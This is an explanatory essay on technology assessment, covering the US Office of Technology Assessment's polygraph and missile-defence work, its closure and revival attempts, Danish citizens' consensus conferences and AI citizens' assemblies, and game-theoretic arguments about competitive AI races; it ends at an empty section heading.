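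Federal agencies conducted about 23,000 polygraph examinations in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973. On 3 February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked the office to assess the scientific evidence for the test. The committee's chairman and its senior minority member both supported the request. Five weeks later President Reagan authorised agencies to require polygraph tests when they investigated leaks of classified information. In October the administration announced that agencies could also test employees who had access to highly classified information, even if they were not suspected of anything.

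The Office of Technology Assessment published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983. Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Boston University, led the research. The twelve-member advisory panel included the president of a firm known for its polygraph work, an official from the public employees' department of a trade union federation, a law professor and several psychologists who had studied the test. Those who supplied information or commented on drafts included the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, polygraph examiners and a civil liberties group.

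The committee had asked only about scientific validity, so the office left aside privacy, ethics and constitutional rights. It found ten field studies of criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. On average, examiners correctly identified 86 percent of guilty people and 76 percent of innocent people, but the figure for innocent people ranged from 12.5 to 94.1 percent across studies. The office concluded that the test did better than chance in investigations of particular crimes, though with substantial error rates. It found only four studies relevant to routine testing of employees and job applicants, and none showed that the test worked for that purpose.

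Routine testing can also accuse many innocent people, as the study's final chapter, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Conclusions*, shows with an example. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 employees are guilty, and the test is right 95 percent of the time for guilty and innocent people alike. It will catch about 47 of the guilty, but it will also accuse about 47 of the 950 innocent employees, so half of those who fail the test will be innocent.

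In general, if a proportion *p* of the group is guilty and the test has accuracy *a*, the share of people failing the test who are guilty is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). With one guilty employee in 1,000 and the same 95 percent accuracy, this falls to about 2 percent. Even with 99 percent accuracy, ten innocent people would fail for every guilty one. Police investigating a crime have usually narrowed the list of suspects before testing anyone, which makes *p* much larger.

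The National Security Agency responded that it had seen very few false accusations, and that it cared more about what people disclosed in the interviews before and after a polygraph test than about the readings. The CIA said that classified research supported its use of the polygraph, but the office did not review that research.

In June 1988 the U.S. Congress, in the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, forbade most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, with penalties of up to $10,000. The CIA's internal memorandum *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988) records votes for the bill of 69 to 27 in the Senate and 254 to 158 in the House. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the law affected 85 percent of all the tests then in use.

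Lawmakers used the study. A sponsor of the Senate legislation quoted its conclusion that there was very little evidence for testing employees and applicants. The law also makes a distinction similar to the office's. An employer may still ask a worker to take a test when investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if it reasonably suspects that the worker was involved.

It is less clear that the study changed the outcome. A House committee had already concluded in 1965, and again in 1976, that the evidence for the polygraph was inadequate. Concern for employees' rights, which the study had set aside, was another reason for the law. The committee had asked about federal testing, but the law exempts every government employer, so federal agencies were free to continue. Security firms and drug companies may also still test some job applicants, a use for which the office had found almost no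 evidence. The study probably strengthened a case that many members already accepted.

### Missile defence and the office's influence

The office's most disputed work concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a background paper for the office on using directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, in space. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, charged that at least one division of the office had put the political goal of discrediting the initiative ahead of objective analysis. It also complained that Carter's paper disclosed highly sensitive information. It reported that experts from the initiative's own office and from Los Alamos National Laboratory had questioned the paper's accuracy.

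John Gibbons, the office's director, asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. In the same report, Heritage praised the office's independence and quality controls, and was most concerned about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Senator Jesse Helms went much further in 1988, calling the office's work on the initiative "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, later defended the office, arguing that the missile defence technology clearly would not work as its supporters claimed.

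The director had chosen the reviewers, so they could hardly settle a charge of bias against his office. But if a report found that a president's favourite weapons programme would not work, his supporters were likely to think it partisan, whoever wrote it.

Advocates credit the office with large savings. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, published by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Ralph Nader founded, repeats two of their claims. One is that a study of computer upgrades saved the Social Security Administration more than $350 million. The other is that studies of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidised substitutes for oil, led Congress to abolish it and saved tens of billions of dollars. Neither claim separates the office's contribution from other causes, such as the sharp fall in oil prices in the 1980s, which also weakened the case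 for synthetic fuels.

In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints from colleagues that most of the office's studies sat unused in a warehouse. Congress did use the polygraph study, but it is hard to show that members would have voted differently without it.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the office's budget, admitted that it did good work. His main argument against the office was that the Congressional Research Service, the National Academy of Sciences and the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, could do the same studies.

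Some Republicans disagreed. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes Senator Charles Grassley, a member of the office's board since 1987, who pointed out that 58 percent of its staff had doctorates, compared with 4 percent at the Accounting Office. Grassley argued that without an unbiased source, Congress would have to rely on organisations with a stake in keeping programmes going. Representative Henry Hyde supported a compromise that would have moved most of the analysts into the Congressional Research Service and cut their budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought a merger would harm the research service, and the final law did not include one. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office.

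Other complaints about the office were older. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that too many of its reports had arrived well after Congress made its decisions. The charge of bias went back at least to 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that the office's studies always agreed with Senator Edward Kennedy. By 2004 a writer in *The New Atlantis* considered the belief that the office was biased the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving it.

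Cost alone is a weak explanation for the office's closure, because it took less than one percent of Congress's budget. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, wrote in 1995 that the office was small and got lost in the rush to downsize. He told Duffany that its highly visible work on missile defence also contributed to its trouble.

The office's design had left it with few defenders. Its main clients were committee chairs, and Democrats had chaired every House committee for as long as the office had existed. In January 1995 those chairs lost their posts and much of their power to protect it. The House did not formally appoint its members to the office's board that year. Most other members of Congress had never been able to request a study. Because the office's reports made no recommendations, no industry or campaign group had a particular reason to fight for it. Dividing the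 board's seats equally between the parties may have helped keep the studies balanced, but it did not give both parties a reason to keep the office.

### Replacements and attempts at revival

The General Accounting Office, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, gradually took over some of the work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and it studied the use of biometric technologies at the border. It had published 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, with plans to expand from 49 staff to as many as 140. The agency told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019. It also produces two-page briefings, including one that month on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Unlike the old office,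 the team has no bipartisan board. Congress guides its assessments mainly through reports attached to spending bills, without a separate statute.

In 2018 Congress also commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on how to organise themselves. The academy's 2019 report recommended strengthening the Accountability Office's team and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a small office under a congressional science adviser. It neither evaluated nor recommended reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, told a House committee that it would be wrong to conclude that the panel thought revival was a terrible idea. But he doubted that support for it would last, because Congress had chosen not to revive the office for 25 years.

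The academy was at least as worried about Congress's ability to use the advice it already received. Committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and staff in members' offices were spending more of their time on messages from constituents. If the main problem is Congress's ability to use advice, another agency writing reports would solve only part of it.

Because the 1972 statute is still law, Congress could restart the office largely by funding it and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million for fiscal 2020, but the final spending act left the money out. Thirty-four House Democrats asked for $6 million for fiscal 2026 in a letter on 2 May 2025, describing the old office's work as relevant and unbiased (Center for Study of Responsive Law, 2025). Support in the House has narrowed, however. A bill to rename and modernise the office had 51 co-sponsors in the 2019–2020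 Congress, including one Republican. In the 2023–2024 Congress it had 11, all Democrats.

The replacement also came under threat when House Republicans proposed cutting the Accountability Office's budget by almost half for fiscal 2026. Gene Dodaro, who led the agency, warned in June 2025 that he would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and cut back investment in science and technology. The cut did not become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) reports that the agency received $811.9 million under the act of November 2025.

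In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a smaller cut, to $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, after voting 33 to 27 against an amendment to provide more. The Senate committee had not produced its own bill by the end of July. The House bill contained no money for the Office of Technology Assessment, which still existed in law but was not operating.

### The argument for such an office on AI

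Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, says Congress has not been prepared for the technical questions its legislation now raises, and gives the rapid spread of AI as an example. He wants members to have "forward-looking, non-partisan technical expertise". Peha argues that members can and should disagree about national priorities, but need a shared understanding of the facts and their options. Grassley's 1995 argument is, if anything, stronger for AI, because the companies that build the most capable models know more about them than anyone else and have a great deal to gain or lose from regulation.

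Most advocates of reviving the office also want to change it. Daniel Schuman, president of the American Governance Institute, wants an independent body with its own budget line and close ties to members. He and his co-author Zachary Graves propose that it produce reports faster and cover ethics as well as technical questions. They would also have it borrow methods for involving the public from foreign assessment bodies, as Richard Sclove had urged in the Wilson Center's report. They would make the office more accessible to members who do not lead committees, which could give it more defenders than it had in 1995.

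The usual objection is that the advice would arrive too late. If a study of AI takes 18 months, developers may have replaced the models it describes before it appears. Defenders of the old office reply that it also gave Congress briefings, testimony and short papers, often well before a full report was ready. The polygraph study took nine months from request to publication, and Congress then took more than four years to pass a law, so the study caused little of the delay. This reply is stronger for questions that will probably outlast several generations of models, such as who should pay when an AI agent causes a loss. But an account of what the newest model can do may be out of date within months.

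Congress may also ignore advice that arrives on time. Morgan and Peha wrote in 2003 that people outside Congress would have to persuade it that it needed better technical advice, because most members were unlikely to act otherwise. They may well be right, but this puts an expert adviser in an awkward position, because an office that needs public pressure to be created will probably need more of it whenever its findings annoy the party in power.

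Some governments now have institutes that test AI models directly. The 1972 Act did not allow the Office of Technology Assessment to test technology itself. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, study questions such as whether models can help with cyberattacks and how easily users can get around their safeguards. The institute has tested some models before their release. When the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1983 that the research on routine polygraph testing was thin, it could only report the gap, while an institute with its own laboratory could have run the missing experiments.

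Such an institute does less than the American office to work out what the evidence means for policy. The office was supposed to examine economic, social and political effects as well as technical ones, and to compare the options open to Congress. A test of whether a model can find security flaws in software does not settle whether hospitals should use the model or who should be liable for its mistakes. The British institute is also an advisory body, and it cannot forbid a company to release a model that does badly in its tests.

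## The case for assessment by citizens: Denmark and its followers in Europe

How much misuse of AI a country should risk to make hospital computers safer is partly a question of values. Supporters of participatory technology assessment want ordinary citizens to weigh such questions after hearing from experts.

In *Democracy and technology*, Richard Sclove (1995) argued that democratic politics should take precedence over conventional economic reasoning when a society decides about technology. He thought that cars, computers and hybrid crops contribute to problems as different as the subordination of workers and the public's withdrawal from politics, and that the engineers and officials responsible rarely consider these effects. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he complained that companies and government departments make many of the most important choices through "covert politics".

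Sclove developed the argument in his 2010 report for the Wilson Center. Every assessment begins with a decision about which effects to study, and he holds that this decision always depends on values. Even experts who disagree with one another are usually better off and better educated than most people, and they tend to want research funding without much government interference. They also have a motive, usually unconscious, to play down ethical questions, because their expertise earns them no deference on those questions.

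Consulting interest groups helps, but Sclove thinks it leaves gaps. He imagines a study, done decades ago, of private cars, home air conditioning and other technologies that made American neighbourhoods less sociable. A consumer group would have asked about price and safety, a union about wages, and an environmental group about air pollution. Probably nobody would have asked whether neighbours would stop talking to each other, which is the sort of question Amish churches asked about the telephone.

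He also compares two reports on mapping the human genome, one by the Office of Technology Assessment in 1988 and one by a Danish citizens' panel in 1989. The American study covered social and ethical questions in one chapter, 11 of its 218 pages, and the summary that members of Congress were likely to read included nothing of substance from that chapter. The Danish panel put its social concerns first. It recalled the eugenic programmes of the 1930s, and 14 of its 15 members wanted a law against most screening of fetuses for conditions such as colour-blindness or left-handedness.

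Sclove chose and interpreted this example himself, and he acknowledges that the American study had far more technical detail. The comparison is good evidence that citizens raise different subjects than experts do, but weaker evidence that they judge those subjects better, since anyone who thinks parents should decide for themselves about screening would consider the panel's proposal a mistake.

### From invitation to report

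The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament created in 1986, developed the consensus conference to give citizens this role. For each conference, the board looked for a disputed topic that parliament would soon have to deal with. The topic also had to be broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The steering committee that oversaw the arrangements might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group.

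To recruit the panel, the board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Anyone interested sent a one-page letter about their background and why they wanted to take part. From the 100 to 200 replies, the board picked 12 to 16 people who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no special knowledge of the subject. The panel was not a random sample, because people who answer such an invitation are probably more confident and public-spirited than average.

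The panel prepared over two weekends. On the first, members discussed a background paper with a neutral facilitator and began to draft their own questions. The board then looked for people who could answer them, including scientists, ethicists and representatives of industry, unions and environmental groups. On the second weekend, members read more and refined the questions. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, adds that the citizens chose the experts from the organisers' suggestions.

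The public conference lasted four days, usually in the parliament building. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day the panel cross-examined the experts and sent them away, then spent the rest of that day and all of the next writing its report. On the last day the experts could correct factual errors but not comment on the conclusions. The panel then presented the report, typically 15 to 30 pages long, at a national press conference.

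Members worked towards agreement through discussion, without majority votes or bargaining, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format. They did not always succeed, and many reports listed their remaining disagreements. Dutch organisers who borrowed the method in 1993 dropped the aim of consensus. They published majority and minority opinions and called the event a "public debate".

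A conference of this kind cost about $290,000, by the Wilson Center's estimate, compared with $700,000 to $1.4 million for a typical study by the American office. It was also faster, partly because the panel relied on existing research.

The Danish Board of Technology could ask a panel whether to refuse a technology. Its 1995 *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* asked, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. Panels often judged different uses of a technology separately. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as mere objects, and that modified animals in the wild might crowd out other species. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping modified cows in a fenced field.

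Lars Klüver (1998) wrote in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* that lay people do "as fine a job as an ethicist could" and have a political credibility that no single academic can match. Klüver worked for the board and later directed it, so he had an interest in the method's reputation. His point about credibility is still plausible, because it is harder for politicians to dismiss a panel of office workers and cleaners as a lobby.

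### The 1987 conference on gene technology

The first conference, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, parliament declined to fund work on genetically modified animals in the government's first biotechnology research programme. Advocates often cite this decision as proof that a citizens' panel can change policy. It was milder than a ban, since a company could in principle still have paid for such research.

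It is uncertain how much the conference affected parliament's funding decision. Denmark was already unusually cautious. In 1986 parliament had prohibited releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment, although the environment minister could approve exceptions. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* described the measure as unique among countries' responses because it was an act of parliament. Members who had just passed such a law might well have refused to fund modified animals even if no citizens had advised them. The panel may have drawn their attention to animals in particular, or given hesitant members a reason to vote as they did. To show either effect, a historian would need to know what parliament had intended to fund before the panel met.

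Several decisions that agree with panels' advice are better evidence than one. After a conference on food irradiation in 1989, parliament prohibited it for everything except dry spices. Another panel objected strongly to blood tests for job applicants, and in 1992 parliament banned employers from requiring them, partly because of the panel's conference, according to Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010). However, the board held 24 conferences between 1987 and 2005, and supporters of the method repeatedly cite the same few successes.

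### Economists before a lay panel

Anders Blok studied how experts and citizens interacted at a conference held in May 2003 on environmental economics, which puts a monetary value on things like clean air so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of a policy. The subject was politically charged. A right-of-centre government had taken office in 2001 promising "more environment for money", and had set up an institute under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician well known for disputing environmentalists' claims. Critics suspected that the institute existed to justify spending cuts.

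Nineteen experts testified, nine of them economists. One of their main disagreements was over the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. At a discount rate of *r*, damage of *D* in *t* years counts today as *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. A million kroner of damage 50 years from now counts as about 228,000 kroner at 3 percent, but only about 54,000 at 6 percent, so the choice of rate can decide whether preventing the damage seems worthwhile.

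An environmental sociologist on the expert panel proposed a discount rate of zero, which would give future damage its full weight. She knew this would undermine the economists' whole method. Her proposal forced the economists to argue about the rate in public, and the citizens saw how much they disagreed. A natural scientist pressed them on another weakness of the method, that no calculation can include risks nobody has thought of yet.

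The panel accepted environmental economics as a practical tool, provided that analysts stated their uncertainties openly, people from other disciplines checked their work, and politicians kept responsibility for ethical decisions. The citizens also wanted economists to agree on a discount rate, because they feared that someone could otherwise manipulate the results.

Blok thinks the economists did badly because they failed to examine their own social position and values, and so misunderstood how the citizens judged experts' credibility. The project's coordinator told him that panel members had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen. Some of the economists later made the same complaint about the citizens.

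This is encouraging for supporters of such panels, because people with no training in economics found a crucial assumption. But a dissenting expert helped them find it, and their report repeated some of the sociologist's points almost word for word. A panel that hears no such dissenter may miss the problem, so whoever selects the experts has considerable influence over the result. Blok attended the public sessions and studied the documents but had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he had to infer from its report which experts it had trusted.

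The organisers also influence the result by how they frame the issue. The introductory material in 2003 assumed that environmental economics would become more important, which Blok thinks made outright rejection look unrealistic. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares a Swiss panel on electricity with a French one on genetically modified food, both held in 1998, and likewise concludes that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on this framing. A panel asked how schools should use AI, for example, would have little opportunity to consider whether they should use it at all.

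### Changing a technology while it is still in development

The Dutch approach of constructive technology assessment tries to influence the people designing a technology, whereas a consensus conference usually judges it from outside. Johan Schot and Arie Rip, who helped to develop the approach, wanted developers to meet users and others whom the product would affect, compare expectations with them, and revise the design in response. Developers would repeat this process because nobody can foresee every effect at the start. A government can also support small protected trials in which makers and users learn from each other before the product competes in the market.

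This is one answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because it spreads control over the whole period of development instead of relying on a single early forecast. It is less suitable for refusing a technology, because the developer usually decides which suggestions to accept, and the discussion is more about how to build the product than whether to build it.

A consensus conference can have a similar effect on a company. In the early 1990s a Danish panel deplored the design of animals to withstand industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, then reconsidered its research strategy, according to the Wilson Center. This account, which comes from Klüver, does not identify which projects, if any, the company dropped. Still, a company has a commercial reason to learn early what the public will reject, and a member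 of the Danish Council of Industry said the critical environment had helped developers improve their products.

### Do governments listen?

Critics of citizens' panels usually object that governments consult the panels and then ignore them. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, investigated this by surveying members of the Danish parliament by post and interviewing some of them in depth. He also reported a representative opinion poll on whether the public knew about the conferences.

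Participedia gives figures from a European study of the same question, probably Joss's. Three-quarters of members knew about the conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13 percent of the members who knew about them, or about one member in ten overall, thought they sometimes led to debates or initiatives in parliament, such as new laws or guidelines. The Wilson Center reports that 35 percent of the public were familiar with the conferences by 1995, a high figure for a government advisory procedure.

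Members were more positive about the conferences in interviews, and several took conference reports down from their office shelves to show Joss. The two findings are compatible, since a politician may find a report useful without thinking it led to anything. Neither method measures influence directly. Politicians may understate it because they like to present decisions as their own, or overstate it because they like to appear respectful of citizens when a researcher asks.

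Bad timing explains some of the neglect. Participedia notes that the board's reports often reached parliament years before members took up an issue, or a few months after they had decided it. In 2003 the government had already committed to environmental economics, and parliament's environment group did not discuss the panel's report. The coordinator told Blok that this lack of interest was unusual and disappointing. *The Danish Consensus Conference* includes timing and institutional commitment among its criteria for judging the format, along with legitimacy, equal opportunity and the resources it requires.

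The best evidence on the other side may come from Canada. In the 1970s the government asked Thomas Berger, a judge, to examine a proposed gas pipeline through the northern wilderness. He questioned experts formally and held hearings in 35 remote towns and settlements, where his staff recorded testimony from nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian people. Inuit hunters contributed to the inquiry's findings on oil spills and on the damage that drifting ice does to the seabed. According to the Wilson Center, the report helped persuade the government to reject the original route in favour of one beside an existing highway. This was a public inquiry rather than a consensus conference, but citizens' evidence evidently can matter when a government has asked for it and has not yet decided.

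Supporters can also reply that a parliament should be free to reject a panel's advice. Nobody elected the panel, and a legislature that always obeyed it would be giving its powers to about 15 volunteers. Joss concluded that participation should assist representative institutions and cannot replace them. He also thought participation more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate, presumably because organised groups can keep pressing for a panel's recommendations after it has disbanded.

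The Danish board also tried to reach the public directly, subsidising more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1991 a European Commission study found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their own country's biotechnology policies. The debates may have contributed to this, although Danes may also have supported the policies simply because the policies were cautious.

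### The end of the public board

At least 16 other countries held conferences modelled on Denmark's. In Britain, 16 lay people questioned experts on plant biotechnology in 1994. Times Higher Education described the conference as a possible new way to narrow the gap between science and the public. *Local steps in an international career* (Seifert 2006) describes Austria's first nationwide conference, held in 2003 on genetic data.

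The Danish government dissolved the board in 2011, according to Participedia. On 20 June 2012 a private non-profit foundation took over its work, keeping much of the name and the same director.

EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an overview by the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, links the change to "block politics". Danish parties had been sharply divided between left and right for a decade. They talked and cooperated less across that divide, so they had less use for independent assessments. Requests for the board to organise parliamentary hearings had fallen markedly over the previous five years. This explanation favours the board, but it fits the American case, where the office also lost its funding at a time of strong party conflict.

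The Danish board chose its own projects, usually six or seven a year from well over 100 suggestions, whereas the American office worked mainly for committee chairs. Parliament seldom commissioned a study, and the board had to keep reminding members that it existed. This independence protected the board from pressure over what to study, but when it closed, few members lost work they had requested.

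The foundation must earn its income from outside clients such as local authorities, government agencies and the European Commission. It expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner in 2012, whereas the public board had received an annual subsidy of about 13 million in the early 2000s. EPTA describes rules for keeping projects independent of the clients who pay for them. But a foundation that depends on commissions may still find it harder to take up questions that no client wants studied.

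### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Most recent proposals for involving the public in AI policy call for a citizens' assembly. This resembles a consensus conference but is usually larger, and its organisers select members by random sampling to match the population.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in November 2025 by the centre, which is part of a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva. Forty citizens from French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents. The assembly covered artificial intelligence as a whole, a much broader subject than those the Danish board thought suitable. Because universities ran it, it had no built-in connection to a legislature, unlike the Danish conferences.

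In Ireland, the demand for a citizens' assembly on AI has come from within parliament. A joint committee on AI published 85 recommendations on 16 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report* (2025). One was for an assembly on AI policy and ethics, as Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reported. The committee repeated it in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. That day its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, said the government "must establish" an assembly, in *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by his party, Fine Gael. His appeal implies that the government had not acted nearly six months after the first report.

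The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report proposing that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The report came out of a meeting of stakeholders, not of randomly selected citizens. A permanent assembly would reduce the problem of timing, because it would be in place before a decision became urgent and could return to a question as the technology changed, which a four-day conference cannot do. Ministers would still not have to reply unless the government agreed in advance to debate each recommendation and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

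## The case that competition defeats selective adoption

Many critics think competition defeats selective adoption, however good the procedure for deciding what to adopt. A government that followed every recommendation of a citizens' assembly would still have rivals that had never held one.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, set out the theory behind this objection in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Scholars mostly use the label to dismiss one another's work. Dafoe thought the claims deserved serious treatment but needed a mechanism, since machines have no will of their own. He proposed competition between groups as the mechanism and called this idea "military–economic adaptationism".

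### How selection replaces choice

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe responded to an old argument against determinism, which holds that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to go through it. He said "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it until one group uses it to gain more income or military strength. That group can then use the extra resources to expand, undercut its neighbours or threaten them. The neighbours can adopt the technology too, or keep refusing and gradually lose resources to the group that uses it. The technology spreads either way, although nobody decided that everyone should have it.

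A study of only surviving communities would leave out some of the failures. A group that gives in survives without its limit, but one that holds out may keep its limit until the group itself disappears.

Groups usually change before a rival defeats them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", an idea he borrows from the history of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash a series of aeroplanes, and governments likewise imagine a war or a trade contest and reform before it comes. This explains how competition can direct policy during long periods of peace. It also makes the theory harder to check, because a government may abandon a limit on a technology out of fear of a rival that posed no real threat.

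Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries until American warships arrived in 1853. He also cites Britain's local power stations, which arguably suited the country's ideas about local democracy but were replaced by a national grid when they became too expensive around the Second World War.

### When the argument applies

Dafoe's 2015 article places limits on how far competition settles choices about technology, and the most prominent is the scale of analysis. Scholars who study inventors and firms closely usually find that ideas, accidents and personal decisions mattered, while those who compare whole civilisations over centuries find regular patterns. He thinks both can be right, much as the wind explains ripples on the sea and the moon explains tides. His theory is therefore much more useful for predicting which kinds of society will be common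 in two hundred years than whether an Amish district will allow cell phones next spring.

The mechanism also requires that the technology give its users a real economic or military advantage, and that the groups be competing for resources they need. Machine tools give such an advantage, but televisions mostly do not. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary is still powerful in domestic politics. He also places environmental limits above competition, since a civilisation can outdo its rivals and still exhaust the resources it depends on.

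Some statistical evidence links competition to adoption. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power in the international system was less concentrated. It attributes this to stronger competition and leaders' fear of attack or coercion. But most of these countries presumably wanted the technologies anyway, so the study shows that rivalry speeds up adoption, not that it overcomes a deliberate refusal.

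### What growth rates do to a refusing group

A formula can illustrate how fast selection might work. Let *s* be the refusing group's initial share of the total, and let *d* be its yearly growth rate minus everyone else's. If growth compounds continuously, the group's share after *t* years is *s*e^(*dt*) / (*s*e^(*dt*) + 1 − *s*).

Suppose two groups start at equal size and the adopters grow 3 per cent a year faster, so that *d* is −0.03 for the refusers. After 50 years the refusers' share has fallen from half to about 18 per cent. The refusers may still have grown in absolute terms. At 1 per cent a year, they would be about 65 per cent larger than at the start. Whether the refusers have been defeated depends on whether the adopters want their land, customers or obedience, and can now take them.

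Now suppose that a refusing group makes up 0.1 per cent of a country's population and grows 2.5 points a year faster than its neighbours, because its members have more children and most of the children stay. After 50 years its share is about 0.35 per cent. The share depends on net growth, and technology is only one part of that, so refusing technology may still have slowed the group's growth. If it did so by 1 point a year, births and retention must have added 3.5 points.

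The Amish are the obvious group to compare with the second example, but a rising share of the population does not imply a rising share of wealth or weapons. A group growing at this rate would need more than 270 years to become half the population. Until then, it would depend on its neighbours' tolerance and on the protection of a state that had adopted modern arms.

AI could make the first example much more severe. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give about even odds that by the end of the century AI will automate work widely and cause "explosive growth", a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year. If adopters grew at 30 per cent a year and refusers at 3 per cent, the refusers' share would fall from half to 18 per cent in less than seven years. A country in this position could not wait decades, as an Amish district can, to see how a device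 affects other people. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation might prevent such growth, but they think this would generally require lasting global coordination, which may be infeasible because the incentives to build advanced AI are strong and the cost of training it keeps falling.

The calculation assumes that refusers gain nothing from the adopters' growth. But refusers might sell to the adopters, buy cheaper goods from them or copy their medicines, any of which would slow the divergence.

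### Enforcement and assurance

Growth rates describe what happens after groups have chosen. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain why they choose as they do. In the table, countries A and B each decide whether to adopt or refuse a technology. The numbers are again invented, and a higher number is better for the country that receives it.

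| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma: payoff to A, B | Trust dilemma: payoff to A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A refuses, B adopts | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| A adopts, B refuses | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both adopt | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A does better by adopting, whatever country B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B refuses, and 1 instead of 0 if B adopts. The same is true for B, so both adopt and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refused. Promises to refuse do not help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

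The countries need some form of enforcement that changes the payoffs. If an outside authority imposed a penalty of more than 2 on any country that adopted, refusing would become the better choice in every case. Repetition can sometimes make refusing the better choice too. Suppose the countries face the decision every year, and each refuses only until the other adopts. Adopting then brings 5 once and 1 a year afterwards, compared with 3 every year for refusing. Refusing is worthwhile for a country that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But this works only if countries can see each other's choices and the first to adopt does not gain a permanent lead.

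The trust dilemma differs only in the payoff for adopting alone, which is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the technology is also dangerous to its owner. Each country now prefers to refuse if the other refuses, but still prefers to adopt if the other adopts, so each needs assurance that the other will refuse. If A thinks B will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 3*p* to A on average and adopting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). A should therefore refuse if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to refuse.

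The more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies this game to AI, uses a payoff of 10 when both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, each side needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

Inspections can provide assurance even without any penalty, because neither side expects to gain from a violation that the other will detect and respond to. But monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets too. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that this is the main reason arms control is rare.

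In some cases neither remedy is needed, because both sides are better off adopting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Over a whole race, the expected totals are 68 for unsafe play and 59 for safe play, before counting the risk of losing everything that unsafe play builds up. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety becomes the better result. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about whether there is any dilemma to solve.

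### The argument applied to AI

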